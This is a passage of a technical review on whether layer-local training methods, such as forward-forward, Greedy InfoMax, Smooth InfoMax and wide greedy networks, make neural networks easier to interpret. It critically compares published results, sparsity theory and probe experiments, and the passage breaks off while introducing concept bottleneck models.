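In a forward-forward network, no gradient passes between layers. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) describes the method as fitting a sequence of networks with one hidden layer each, so it closely resembles greedy layerwise training. Adamson (2025), in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, trained MNIST networks of 2 to 32 layers, with 30 random starts for each configuration. For a given layer width, a layer at a given depth needed the same number of passes through the data to reach 70% accuracy at telling positive from negative examples, regardless of how many layers were above it, as expected when layers train in isolation. Deeper layers took longer to improve,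 and the whole network's accuracy followed that of the shallow layers more closely than that of the deeper ones.

To classify a new image, the user tries every label, adds up the goodness across the layers (usually leaving out the first) and picks the label with the highest total. This takes one pass per label. A quicker alternative is to fit a linear classifier to the activations. On MNIST, Brenig and Timofte got 98.0% by trying every label, 93.8% with the linear classifier, and 98.8% with an ordinary backpropagation network. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding figures were 46.7%, 47.6% and 57.7%, all low because their fully connected networks were poorly suited to that dataset.

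### Sparse ensembles, with and without isolation

In *Emergent Representations in Networks Trained with the Forward-Forward Algorithm*, Tosato and colleagues (2025) found that forward-forward networks tend to concentrate activity in a few neurons. Each class activated its own small group of neurons, which they call an ensemble, while most of the layer stayed silent. They compare these ensembles to groups of neurons that neuroscientists have observed in sensory areas of the cortex. The goodness score doesn't require neurons to represent classes, or activity to be concentrated: a layer with activations (2, 0, 0, 0) and a layer with (1, 1, 1, 1) both have a goodness of 4.

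They measured sparsity with a formula from Hoyer. For a layer with $n$ neurons and activations $h$,

$$S(h)=\frac{\sqrt{n}-\lVert h\rVert_1/\lVert h\rVert_2}{\sqrt{n}-1}$$

where $\lVert h\rVert_1$ is the sum of the activations (none of which is negative here) and $\lVert h\rVert_2$ is the length of the vector. The score is 1 when a single neuron is active and 0 when all are equally active. For (2, 0, 1, 0), the sum is 3 and the length is about 2.24, which gives a score of 0.66. Multiplying every activation by the same number leaves the score unchanged, so it measures how concentrated the activity is and not how strong.

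Tosato and colleagues trained three kinds of network on four image datasets. The first used forward-forward. The second used the same goodness objective but was trained by backpropagation, so gradients crossed between layers. The third was an ordinary classifier trained by backpropagation on cross-entropy. This choice of networks is valuable because comparing the first two comes close to the clean test of isolation described earlier.

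Sparse ensembles appeared in the network that combined backpropagation with the goodness objective, but typically not in the ordinary classifier. So a network doesn't need isolated layers to develop them, and the goodness objective looks like the main cause. A researcher who compared only forward-forward with an ordinary classifier might well have credited local learning for the large difference between them.

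How useful these ensembles are for interpretability depends on how the researchers identified them. They compared each neuron's response to a class with the responses of the other neurons in its layer, whereas the selectivity index compares a neuron's response to one class with its own responses to the others. Under the researchers' rule, a neuron that fires strongly for everything would belong to every ensemble. Membership in the "7" ensemble therefore shows that a neuron is prominent when the network processes a 7, but only the overlap between ensembles can show whether it is specific to 7s.

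Some neurons in the forward-forward networks belonged to more than one ensemble. A shared neuron could be easy to interpret, for example if it responds to sleeves and the two classes are shirts and coats, or it could be an ordinary polysemantic neuron. Ensemble membership can't distinguish these cases because it records which classes activate a neuron, not what in the image activates it.

Ensembles also appeared for classes left out of training, which might mean that the network had learned reusable visual features. But every image given to these networks carries a label, and the paper does not state which label the images from unfamiliar classes carried. If they carried the label of a familiar class, that label could have caused some of the activity.

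### Why activity becomes concentrated

Yang (2023), in *A theory for the sparsity emerged in the Forward Forward algorithm*, tried to derive the sparsity mathematically, using the same Hoyer score. An example becomes sparser when the ratio $\lVert h\rVert_1/\lVert h\rVert_2$ falls. If a small change to the weights alters the sum of the activations by $\Delta_1$ and their length by $\Delta_2$, this happens when

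$$\frac{\Delta_1}{\lVert h\rVert_1}<\frac{\Delta_2}{\lVert h\rVert_2}$$

so the sum has to grow proportionally less than the length, or shrink proportionally more.

Yang then works out both changes for one training step on a batch of examples. The loss is the goodness of the negative examples minus that of the positive ones. The theorem is that example $i$, whether positive or negative, becomes sparser if

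$$\lVert h_i\rVert_2\,(A_+-A_-)<\lVert h_i\rVert_1\,(B_+-B_-)$$

with

$$A_{\pm}=\sum_k\lVert h_{\pm k}\odot m_i\rVert_1\cos(x_{\pm k},x_i)$$

$$B_{\pm}=\sum_k\lVert h_{\pm k}\odot m_i\rVert_2\cos(h_i,\,h_{\pm k}\odot m_i)\cos(x_{\pm k},x_i)$$

The plus and minus signs mark the positive and negative examples in the batch. The term $\cos(x_{\pm k},x_i)$ measures how similar example $k$'s input is to example $i$'s, and $m_i$ keeps only the neurons that are active for example $i$. The $A$ terms add up how the other examples change the sum of $i$'s activations, and the $B$ terms add up how they change the length of $i$'s activation vector.

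Yang leaves the intuitive meaning for later work, but a simpler case suggests one. Suppose training only lowers goodness. An example's own contribution to the update shrinks all its activations in proportion, so its sparsity doesn't change. Other examples have different patterns of activity, so their contributions tend to subtract more evenly across the active neurons, which reduces weak activations by a larger proportion. Taking 0.5 from each active neuron in (2, 0, 1, 0) leaves (1.5, 0, 0.5, 0) and raises the sparsity score from 0.66 to 0.74, and further subtraction eventually brings the weaker neuron to zero.

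This fits Yang's check on an untrained layer of 128 neurons. When the training step lowered goodness for a whole batch of 128 images, 59,993 of the 60,000 MNIST training images met the condition for becoming sparser, and the share was smaller with smaller batches. By the same mathematics, raising goodness makes an example less sparse, so training on positive examples alone should spread their activity out. Only the combination of positive and negative examples can explain why both become sparse. In a real forward-forward run with 2,000 neurons, more than half of the examples in a batch became sparser at most steps, and this held for both positive and negative examples.

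The theorem applies to a single, infinitely wide layer with random initial weights and a vanishingly small learning rate. It gives a condition under which an example's activity becomes sparser, but does not guarantee that most examples meet it. In Yang's tests, which used MNIST alone, the share of examples predicted to become sparser only roughly matched the share that did. Yang describes the work as a group report, not a paper. The theorem also does not address what the neurons represent, because activity can concentrate in a few neurons without those neurons corresponding to a class.

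Still, the derivation bears on Tosato and colleagues' control. A one-layer network has no later layers for a gradient to come from, so local and end-to-end training on the same goodness score are identical. The sparsity in Yang's setting therefore cannot result from isolating a layer from later layers' gradients.

### The label in the picture

Tosato and colleagues measured their ensembles with the correct label in the image, so a "7 neuron" might be responding to the pixel that stands for 7.

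A neuron that seems specific to one digit probably responds to the digit's shape as well as the label pixel. If the classes are balanced, each label appears equally often in positive and negative examples, so a neuron that detected only the label would not help its layer tell them apart, and neither would one that detected only the shape. The layer has to combine the two. An easy way to do this is to give a neuron a large weight on the 7 pixel, weights that match the strokes of a 7, and a threshold so high that it fires only when both are present. Such neurons would form an ensemble for 7s when the labels are correct, but they could fail to fire on a clear 7 if the label pixel were missing.

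Brenig and Timofte's plots of activations suggest that part of the neat organisation in forward-forward networks depends on the label put into the image. They used t-SNE, which draws long lists of numbers as points on a plane and puts similar lists close together. In a forward-forward network trained on MNIST, images whose true class matched the label produced much more activity and formed their own cluster. Without a label, the classes were much harder to separate. The classes of unlabelled images were much easier to separate in a network trained by backpropagation with goodness at the last layer only. These are visual impressions, and t-SNE can distort distances.

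A more direct test would put each of the ten labels on each image and record every neuron's response in a ten-by-ten table, with a row for each true class and a column for each label. A neuron that recognises 7s would respond across the whole row for true 7s, and only this kind could be called a "7 neuron" without qualification. One that recognises a label would respond down that label's column, and one that requires a particular class and a particular label together would respond in a single cell.

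The form of the label also affects what a network learns. If the label is confined to one corner of the image, a convolutional filter misses it at most positions. Scodellaro and colleagues therefore spread the label across the whole image, either by overlaying a faint wave pattern or by altering the shapes in the picture, in a different way for each class. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network reached 60.9% accuracy with the waves and 68.6% with the altered shapes, compared with 85.4% for the same network trained with backpropagation.

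Scodellaro and colleagues attribute the lower score to a shortcut, in which the network detects the wave pattern and ignores the object. Their class activation maps, which show the image regions that contribute most to a prediction, support this to some extent. With waves, the strongest regions lay mostly along the borders of the image, whereas with altered shapes they were more localised. The deeper layers also gained less in the network trained with waves. But the wave pattern cannot be the whole shortcut, because CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of images in each class, so each pattern appears equally often with matching and non-matching images. The network presumably combines the pattern with a crude feature of the picture, such as the background colour. Someone who knew that the layer's objective was to judge whether a label fits would still not know which image features the layer used.

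On MNIST, where such shortcuts matter less, the maps looked more sensible. For an image of a 2, the forward-forward and backpropagation networks relied on the same three parts of the digit but weighted them differently. For a 7, the forward-forward network's second layer relied more on the inside of the horizontal stroke, and its third layer relied more on the stroke's edges. These are individual examples, and nobody scored how well people could use the maps.

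### What a layer keeps when only the label matters

Hinton expected a network trained this way to ignore whatever in the image does not correlate with the label, since positive and negative examples differ only in the label. Brenig and Timofte tested this by training networks to recognise whether an image was upright or rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. They then froze each network and tested whether a linear classifier fitted to its last three layers could still recover the ordinary class, such as which digit the image showed. The table gives that classifier's accuracy in per cent. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Fashion-MNIST small greyscale pictures of clothing.

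| Training on rotation | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, cross-entropy | 97 | 89 | 79 | 50 |
| Backpropagation, goodness at the last layer | 97 | 88 | 78 | 52 |
| Backpropagation, goodness at every layer | 69 | 79 | 67 | 48 |
| Forward-forward | 76 | 79 | 49 | 44 |

In the third row's network, gradients flowed as usual, yet the class was much harder to recover than when only the last layer had a goodness score. Giving every layer its own score accounts for the entire drop in recoverability on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but less than half of it on SVHN. Isolating the layers, or something else about forward-forward, seems to cause the rest of the drop on SVHN.

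Brenig and Timofte extended the finding that some image classifiers discard useful detail early on. They reproduced much of the effect without isolating the layers. Their first layer was often among the worst at recognising rotation, but it sometimes gave better results on the digits than the later ones, presumably because it had discarded the least detail.

A layer that discards irrelevant information might be easier to interpret because it leaves less to explain. As with the image classifiers, though, a poor score may mean only that the information became harder to extract, not that the layer discarded it.

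The design of the examples matters as much as the training rule. Hinton also proposed a version of forward-forward without labels, in which the positive examples are real images and the negative ones are composites of several images. When Brenig and Timofte trained this version on rotated MNIST digits, a linear classifier recovered the rotation with 97.6% accuracy and the digit with 97.9%. The layers were still isolated, but they had to represent much more of the image to distinguish real images from composites.

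### Neurons with a category assigned in advance

Another way to avoid dependence on a label in the image is to tie particular neurons to particular categories. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) make the most direct claim that local training produces monosemantic neurons, in *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*. They were inspired by the brain's visual system, where neurons at successive stages respond to increasingly abstract things, apparently without a global error signal.

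Tang and colleagues' method, which they call class-specific routing, divides every layer into groups, one for each broad category, such as dogs. During training, an input goes only to the group for its own category, and the groups share no weights, so each category has its own small network with several layers.

In place of labels in the image, the method uses pairs. A positive pair is the sum of two inputs from the same category, and a negative pair is the sum of two inputs from different categories. Each layer $l$ has its own loss,

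$$\mathcal{L}^{(l)}=-\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(G^{(l)}(x_{\text{pos}})-\theta_{\text{pos}}\big)-\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(\theta_{\text{neg}}-G^{(l)}(x_{\text{neg}})\big)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over pairs and the goodness $G^{(l)}$ is the mean squared activation of the group in use. No gradient passes between layers.

For the interpretability experiments, Tang and colleagues trained a three-layer module on the output of CLIP, a large model that represents images and text in a common form, rather than on the images themselves. The photographs came from ImageNet, with its thousand classes merged into about 300 broad categories, and STL-10, which has ten classes.

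They then found the 20 images that activated each neuron most and used CLIP to measure how similar those images were to one another. They kept the neurons whose images were most similar. For each of these neurons, the language model GPT-5.4-mini wrote a caption for every image and one sentence describing what the images had in common. GPT-5.4-mini and a second language model, Gemini-3-Flash, then read the captions and marked whether each image fitted the description. The alignment score is the share of images that fitted.

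Across 430 neurons and 8,600 images, the average was 0.829 with the first evaluator and 0.824 with the second. The evaluators gave the same mark 91% of the time. Since both said yes to about 83% of the images, they would have agreed on roughly 71% by chance, so their agreement is better than chance but less impressive than the 91% suggests. Tang and colleagues also inspected the neurons and found a progression with depth. Their examples are a first-layer neuron for eggnog, a second-layer neuron for things that fasten or link, such as chains, knots and padlocks, and a third-layer neuron for water in the background.

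The high scores come from a favourable sample. It contained only the 430 neurons whose top images CLIP rated as similar, and such images are easy to describe in one sentence. The average over all the neurons in the module could be much lower.

The test also uses only the images at the top of each neuron's list. A neuron that responds most to eggnog and almost as much to motorcycles would get a perfect score if eggnog filled the first 20 places. To show that a neuron is monosemantic, a researcher would have to sample images across its whole range of activity and check whether it responds to eggnog images that were not on the list. The two evaluator models were given captions instead of the images, and one of them had also written the captions and descriptions.

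Most importantly, Tang and colleagues compare their scores only with a threshold of 0.5 from earlier work. They report no scores for CLIP's own neurons, an untrained module, a sparse autoencoder (a small network commonly trained to split activations into nameable features), or the same module trained by backpropagation. CLIP's output already groups images by meaning, so some of these might do nearly as well. Without the backpropagation comparison in particular, the result can't be credited to local learning.

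Routing makes that comparison more important because it supplies much of the structure that the neurons later display. If a group of neurons trains only on dogs, some of them will probably respond most strongly to dog-related features. Tang and colleagues argue that a group that never sees other categories has to find distinctions within its own, such as breeds. But the negative pairs contain inputs from other categories, and the loss falls when the group responds less to them. The groups therefore learn something about the boundary between categories, which makes it harder to say why finer distinctions appear.

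*Closed-Form Feedback-Free Learning with Forward Projection* (2025) compares backpropagation with Forward Projection, which, like forward-forward, trains without it. Forward Projection sets target values for each hidden layer that encode the label, so a researcher can convert a layer's activity back into a prediction of the label. On medical images, explanations from the sixth layer scored 0.61 on a standard measure of discrimination, where 0.5 is chance. GradCAM, a common way to highlight important image regions, scored 0.59 on networks trained with backpropagation. The spread was more than 0.1 either way, so although decoding a hidden layer was convenient, the resulting explanations were only about as informative as GradCAM's, and neither method did very well.

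Tang and colleagues also trained networks from scratch with their method. They compared the accuracy of these networks with that of networks trained with backpropagation and earlier forward-forward methods, using STL-10, mentioned above, and CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 98.8% | 87.9% | 91.7% | 65.9% |
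| Original forward-forward | 94.0% | 60.6% | – | – |
| Best earlier forward-forward variant | 98.2% | 74.9% | 66.7% | 48.7% |
| Group-contrastive forward-forward | 98.4% | 75.8% | 68.4% | 49.9% |

The method improves slightly on earlier variants but stays 12 to 23 points behind backpropagation on everything harder than handwritten digits. We would learn the most about local training from the neurons of these networks, since no end-to-end model prepared their inputs, but Tang and colleagues report alignment scores only for the modules trained on CLIP.

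## Self-supervised modules trained in isolation on speech and images

Greedy InfoMax has been compared with a network trained end to end on the same kind of objective, a comparison that Tang and colleagues' study lacked. In *Putting An End to End-to-End*, Löwe, O'Connor and Veeling (2019) derived it from contrastive predictive coding (CPC), an end-to-end method. They gave each block, which they call a module, its own copy of CPC's loss and stopped the gradients between modules. Both methods are self-supervised, meaning that the training signal comes from the data rather than from human labels.

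### Picking out the snippet that comes next

In *Greedy InfoMax* (Löwe, 2020), each block learns to pick out the true later snippet of speech from a set of random ones. To do this, it has to represent whatever nearby snippets share. The paper gives the example of "cats" and "awe" taken from one recording, which have the same speaker and emotion. A snippet from another recording is unlikely to match both.

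Let $z_t$ be a block's output for the snippet at time $t$. The block scores a candidate $z_j$ for the snippet $k$ steps later with $f_k(z_j,z_t)=\exp(z_j^{\top}W_k z_t)$, where $W_k$ is a learned table of weights. The loss, called InfoNCE, is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_k \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{f_k(z_{t+k},z_t)}{\sum_{z_j\in X}f_k(z_j,z_t)}\right]$$

where $X$ contains the true snippet and the random ones. As *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) explains, this is the ordinary cross-entropy for choosing the right candidate. If the true snippet scores 6 and three random ones score 1 each, the block gives the true one a probability of 6/9, and the loss is about 0.41. The tables $W_k$ act as the auxiliary head, and a very simple one.

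For images, Löwe and colleagues split a ResNet-50 into three blocks and trained it on STL-10. They cut each picture into a grid of overlapping patches and had each block identify patches further down the same column. For speech, they used LibriSpeech recordings of 251 people. After training, they froze the networks and fitted linear classifiers to the final outputs. The supervised networks in the table learned from labels. Accuracy is in per cent.

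| Training | STL-10 object | Speaker | Speech sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 27.0 | 1.9 | 27.6 |
| Supervised, end-to-end | 71.4 | 98.9 | 77.7 |
| Supervised, local | 65.2 | 98.7 | 73.4 |
| InfoNCE, end-to-end (CPC) | 80.5 | 99.6 | 64.9 |
| InfoNCE, local (Greedy InfoMax) | 81.9 | 99.4 | 62.5 |

Greedy InfoMax's lead over CPC on images is smaller than the variation between CPC's own runs, which differed in accuracy by about 3 points. But training the modules in isolation clearly didn't reduce accuracy much.

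In the test most relevant to interpretability, Löwe and colleagues used linear probes to identify the speaker from each layer. The probes did about equally well on Greedy InfoMax and CPC at every layer, even though CPC had a loss only at the top. When networks were trained with labels, local and end-to-end training differed much more, and probes did worse on the middle layers of the end-to-end network than on those of the local one. So the early readability of locally trained classifiers seems to depend on their objective, and isolating blocks need not change what a probe can read. This was a single test, though, and speaker identity is the kind of slowly changing information that InfoNCE rewards. The objective also doesn't suit every kind of data, since a contrastive objective failed in language models with isolated blocks.

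Löwe and colleagues also showed groups of four image patches that strongly excited particular neurons at three depths. The patches looked more meaningful in later blocks. Löwe and colleagues didn't show patches for CPC, so we can't tell whether those would have looked different.

Why does InfoNCE avoid the early loss of information that hurts local classifiers? Löwe and colleagues' answer is that it makes each block preserve as much information about its input as possible. Their argument rests on a lower bound on the mutual information between nearby outputs, which measures how much one reveals about the other:

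$$I(z_{t+k};z_t)\ge\log N-\mathcal{L}$$

Here $N$ is the number of candidates and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss for a single step $k$. Since the loss can't fall below zero, the bound can't exceed $\log N$. The image experiments used 16 random candidates for each true one, so even a loss of zero would guarantee only about four bits of mutual information. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* that InfoNCE is not a valid way to estimate mutual information at all. Their corrected version estimates it accurately but did not make the learned representations more useful. A low InfoNCE loss therefore doesn't prove that a block has kept everything later blocks might need.

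Results on video are more mixed. *Depth-Wise Representation Development Under Blockwise Self-Supervised Learning for Video Vision Transformers* describes networks split into four or six blocks, each with a decoder trained to reconstruct the hidden 90% of a clip. Linear probes for human actions came within 2 percentage points of end-to-end training in the smaller model and within 4 in the larger one. Probes could read actions from earlier blocks in the local networks than in the end-to-end ones, but they read simple properties, such as the orientation of a moving pattern, slightly less well. The last blocks changed the representation very little.

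The extra losses may have caused the shift, as the paper acknowledges, because the local networks had a reconstruction loss at every block and the end-to-end networks had one only at the top. Training the blocks one after another usually changed probe accuracy by less than a percentage point, so inspecting each block before training the next would reduce accuracy much less here than in Sakamoto and Sato's classifiers.

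### Smooth InfoMax

In *Smooth InfoMax*, Denoodt, de Boer and Oramas (2024) changed Greedy InfoMax to make its blocks easier to interpret. They wanted to concentrate information in fewer neurons and to let an inspector alter a block's activations slightly, decode them back into sound and hear a correspondingly slight change. In an ordinary network, altered activations may fall in a region that no real input produces, where the decoder's output means little.

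Their blocks are probabilistic. For each neuron, the block computes a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ from the input, then draws the activation at random:

$$z=\mu+\sigma\odot\epsilon$$

where each entry of $\epsilon$ comes from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1. The same snippet therefore produces slightly different activations each time. Each block's loss is InfoNCE plus $\beta$ times a penalty for departing from the standard normal distribution:

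$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i\left(\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2-\log\sigma_i^2-1\right)$$

A neuron with mean 0 and spread 1 incurs no penalty, but if it has those values for every input, its output is pure noise. A neuron with mean 2 and spread 1 incurs a penalty of 2, and one with mean 0 and spread 0.1 incurs a penalty of about 1.8. Neurons are therefore penalized for carrying information, which probably explains why the trained blocks use fewer of them.

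Denoodt and colleagues conjecture that the resulting space of activations has few gaps, because each input covers a small region instead of a point and the penalty pulls all the regions towards the origin. They also conjecture that the space is smooth, because the block has to give the right answer for every point in an input's region, so neighbouring points come to represent similar things. They borrowed the penalty from the β-VAE, a network that compresses and reconstructs data, in which the penalty typically applies to only one layer.

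The speech model had three such blocks, each with 512 output neurons, followed by a recurrent block without noise or penalty. The two training datasets were LibriSpeech and a set of 851 artificial recordings of syllables such as "gi-ga-bu". The penalty was ten times weaker on LibriSpeech ($\beta=0.001$) than on the artificial speech ($\beta=0.01$), to protect accuracy.

After training, the researchers fitted decoders that turned a block's output back into sound. In one test, they moved the third block's activations gradually from those for "bidi" to those for "baga". The decoded sound changed smoothly, with no nonsense in between. When they decoded real recordings, the vowels came out correctly, but the consonants were often unclear or wrong. They show this test only for Smooth InfoMax, so it does not establish that Greedy InfoMax would have done worse.

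Denoodt and colleagues did compare Smooth InfoMax with Greedy InfoMax in two other tests. They fitted linear classifiers for vowels and speakers at each of the three depths, and the classifiers for Smooth InfoMax had more weights near zero, so they relied on fewer neurons. Histograms of the third block's activations were similar bell curves across Smooth InfoMax's neurons, but some of the histograms for Greedy InfoMax's neurons were off-centre or had a different shape.

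The most detailed test measured how many neurons an inspector would have to change to turn one recording into another. Denoodt and colleagues took a block's activations for a starting recording and replaced the $N$ neurons that differed most from a target recording with the target's values. They then decoded the result. Their error measure is in effect

$$\delta=\frac{\text{distance from the altered sound to the decoded target}}{\text{distance from the decoded start to the decoded target}}$$

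so 0% means that the change fully succeeded and 100% that it had no effect. (The printed formula has a different denominator, which would be zero when the change had no effect, so it can't produce the range they state.) The table gives the error when they replaced 64 of the 512 neurons.

| Block | Artificial speech, Greedy | Artificial speech, Smooth | LibriSpeech, Greedy | LibriSpeech, Smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
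| 1 | 82.4% | 18.0% | 58.0% | 10.6% |
| 2 | 77.8% | 21.0% | 67.0% | 32.5% |
| 3 | 81.1% | 28.0% | 65.7% | 52.0% |

On artificial speech, Smooth InfoMax did about as well with an eighth of its neurons as Greedy InfoMax did with half of its own. On real speech, Smooth InfoMax's advantage shrank from 47 points in the first block to 14 in the third.

Smooth InfoMax was slightly less accurate than Greedy InfoMax at the end of the network. Speaker identification fell from 98.6% to 96.0%, and recognition of speech sounds from 61.8% to 60.2%. The drop was much larger at the first block, where a linear classifier identified the speaker 88.3% of the time with Greedy InfoMax and 68.4% with Smooth InfoMax. Some of the apparent tidiness may therefore come from having less information to store. The error measure wouldn't detect this, because it compares one decoded sound with another and never with the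 original recording.

Using fewer neurons also doesn't make it possible to name what each one represents. Denoodt and colleagues expect their penalty to encourage disentanglement, in which each neuron captures a different property of the data, but they rely on earlier work on β-VAEs and do not check whether any neuron tracks, say, a particular vowel. That earlier work is weaker support than they suggest. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that disentanglement without labels is impossible unless the model and the data both happen to be suited to it. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) found in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* that standard test datasets do happen to be suited to it. When they altered the images slightly but kept the underlying properties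 intact, the leading VAE-based methods stopped disentangling those properties.

The improvement can't come from local training, since both methods isolate their blocks. It must come from the penalty, the random activations or both. Setting $\beta$ to zero would remove the penalty and keep the probabilistic blocks, but Denoodt and colleagues report no such run. Their interpretability tests also don't include an end-to-end network. They say the same design could be built into end-to-end networks, and they link to a toy example. Smooth InfoMax is therefore decent evidence for adding this constraint, but not for isolating blocks. At most, local training makes the constraint convenient to apply at every depth, since each block already has its own loss.

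### Wider layers and tidier classes

In *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-Wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation*, Mansur and Zylberberg (2026) compared local and end-to-end versions of the same networks. They suspected that a wider layer, with more neurons, could keep information that a narrow one would discard.

They used a self-supervised loss called Barlow Twins. The network sees two altered versions of each image, for example with different crops and colours, and an auxiliary head turns each into a list of outputs. Let $C_{ij}$ be the correlation, across a batch of images, between output $i$ for the first version and output $j$ for the second. The loss is

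$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_i(1-C_{ii})^2+\lambda\sum_{i\ne j}C_{ij}^2$$

The first term pushes each output to be the same for both versions, and the second penalizes outputs that repeat one another. The local networks used greedy layerwise training, with the same total of 1,000 passes through the data. Mansur and Zylberberg chose the training settings to suit the end-to-end networks. To measure accuracy on CIFAR-10, they gave each test image the most common label among the 200 training images with the most similar activations.

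The table shows the four-layer network's final accuracy in per cent. Width is relative to a base version with 32 to 256 channels per layer, where a channel is the output of one filter. The last column is from an extra test in which the learning rate fell gradually to zero.

| Width | Local | End-to-end | End-to-end, falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 63.6 | 67.7 | 66.6 |
| 4× | 72.0 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
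| 8× | 75.4 | 77.3 | 77.9 |
| 16× | 77.0 | 77.8 | 77.9 |
| 32× | 78.3 | 75.4 | 77.1 |

Local training overtook end-to-end training at 32 times the base width in all three runs, partly because the end-to-end network got worse during training. In one run its accuracy peaked at 77.4% after 260 passes and then fell to 75.4%, so stopping early would have removed most of the gap. In an eight-layer network, widening from 1× to 16× raised the local version's accuracy by 12 points and barely changed the end-to-end version's. Their final accuracies were then nearly equal, but the end-to-end network's best accuracy during training was still higher. With another self-supervised loss, SimCLR, the four-layer end-to-end network kept a small lead even at 32×.

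Mansur and Zylberberg then examined how the four-layer networks arranged the ten classes, using two measures from Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2024), in *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*. Take the average activations for each class. The ten averages differ along at most nine independent directions. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of the averages along direction $i$, and $w_i$ the variance among images of the same class along that direction. For ten equally common classes, the two measures reduce to

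$$\text{SSF}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{9\sum_i\lambda_i^2},\qquad \text{SNF}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{9\sum_i\lambda_i w_i}$$

Signal-signal factorization (SSF) is 1 when the differences between classes are spread evenly over all nine directions and 1/9 when they all lie along one. Signal-noise factorization (SNF) is high when the classes are far apart relative to the variation within each class. Wakhloo and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions, a simple linear classifier makes fewer errors as these measures rise.

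In the end-to-end networks, SSF fell once the width exceeded 4×, and SNF levelled off at 16×. In the local networks, both kept rising with width. At 32×, the local network finished training with higher SSF and SNF than the end-to-end network reached at any point, so training the end-to-end network for too long doesn't fully explain the difference in geometry, though it does explain most of the difference in accuracy. Mansur and Zylberberg suggest that freezing the early layers may protect class structure that prolonged end-to-end training degrades, but they haven't tested this.

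Better geometry could make the network easier to inspect in some ways. If the classes lie along separate directions with little noise, a linear probe for one class is less likely to pick up another, and removing one class's direction should do less damage to the rest. But the measures show only how well the network separates ten classes that the researchers chose in advance, not which features it uses to do so, such as whether it recognises a horse by its legs or by the grass behind it.

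Like nHSIC, the geometric measures don't describe single neurons. Wakhloo and colleagues present this as an advantage, since geometry can explain how well a population of neurons supports a task without an account of what each neuron does. The winning network is harder to describe neuron by neuron in one respect, because its four layers have 15,360 channels, compared with 480 at the base width.

### A better model of the visual cortex

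Mansur and Zylberberg point out that the brain is also wide and shallow. In *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2*, Parthasarathy, Hénaff and Simoncelli (2023) compare locally trained layers with recordings from real neurons. End-to-end image classifiers predict activity in the late stages of the primate visual system fairly well, but getting better at recognising objects has not made them better at predicting activity in the early areas, V1 and V2. The researchers attribute this to using one loss at the output, which they say constrains the early layers too little.

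They therefore gave each layer a task suited to its capacity. They trained the first two layers of AlexNet with Barlow Twins, passing no gradient between them. They trained the first layer on patches 48 pixels across, slightly shifted and rescaled, and the second on patches twice as wide with stronger distortions. The doubling roughly matches the increase in receptive field size from V1 to V2.

The model was tested on recordings of 103 V2 neurons in macaques that had viewed 450 images of textures and matching noise. It explained 41.7% of the predictable variation in the typical neuron's responses. An AlexNet trained end to end with labels explained 35.3%, and one also trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to images explained 39.7%. The model's ranking of 15 kinds of texture was also much closer to the neurons' ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.56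 and 0.58 for those two networks.

Local training alone did not produce this improvement. When Parthasarathy and colleagues trained the same two layers locally but gave both the strong distortions normally used for end-to-end training, the model predicted V2 worse than standard end-to-end networks did. Predictions were best when patch size and distortion both doubled from the first layer to the second. They did not test this scaled setup with gradients flowing between the layers, so it is unclear whether isolation helped.

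The more brain-like network isn't necessarily easier to interpret. The researchers predicted each real neuron by fitting a weighted combination of the model's activations, so a good fit doesn't require any single neuron in the model to resemble a real one or have a meaning a person can name. The brain is also hard to interpret, and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* observes that neuroscientists have long faced many of the same difficulties as people who study artificial networks. A perfect copy of V2 would be much easier to experiment on than a monkey's V2, but someone would still have to work out what it computes.

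*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) cites work suggesting that artificial networks have denser and more tangled representations than brains do. If a training method made these representations more like the brain's, individual neurons might become easier to name. Predicting V2 responses doesn't test whether a method does this. Parthasarathy and colleagues treat interpretation as future work, and hope that studying their model's structure and responses will reveal how V2 is organised. Their model is at least small, with only two layers and 256 channels.

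## Blocks assigned human concepts: concept bottleneck models

The local objectives described so far give a block a task, such as classifying an image or picking out the next snippet of speech, but mostly leave open what its neurons represent. In a concept bottleneck model, people choose in advance what the first block's outputs mean. Each output predicts one concept, such as "has a black wing", and the second block predicts the label from these concepts alone. Designers can also define a block's role in other ways, such as by how much noise it removes, but concepts have the advantage that a person can check them against the image.

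The concept block needs no auxiliary head, because its loss is computed directly on its output, the concept prediction. In other kinds of local training, a block can store information in any form that its head can decode, a freedom the concept block does not seem to have.

### Three ways to train the two blocks

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared three training schemes. Let $g$ be the concept block and $f$ the label block. For input $x_i$, let $c_i$ be the true concepts and $y_i$ the label, and let $\mathcal{L}_C$ and $\mathcal{L}_Y$ be the penalties for getting them wrong. The independent scheme solves two separate problems:

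$$\min_g\sum_i\mathcal{L}_C\big(g(x_i),c_i\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min_f\sum_i\mathcal{L}_Y\big(f(c_i),y_i\big)$$

The sequential scheme trains the same $g$, freezes it, and trains the label block on its predictions instead of the true concepts:

$$\min_f\sum_i\mathcal{L}_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),y_i\big)$$

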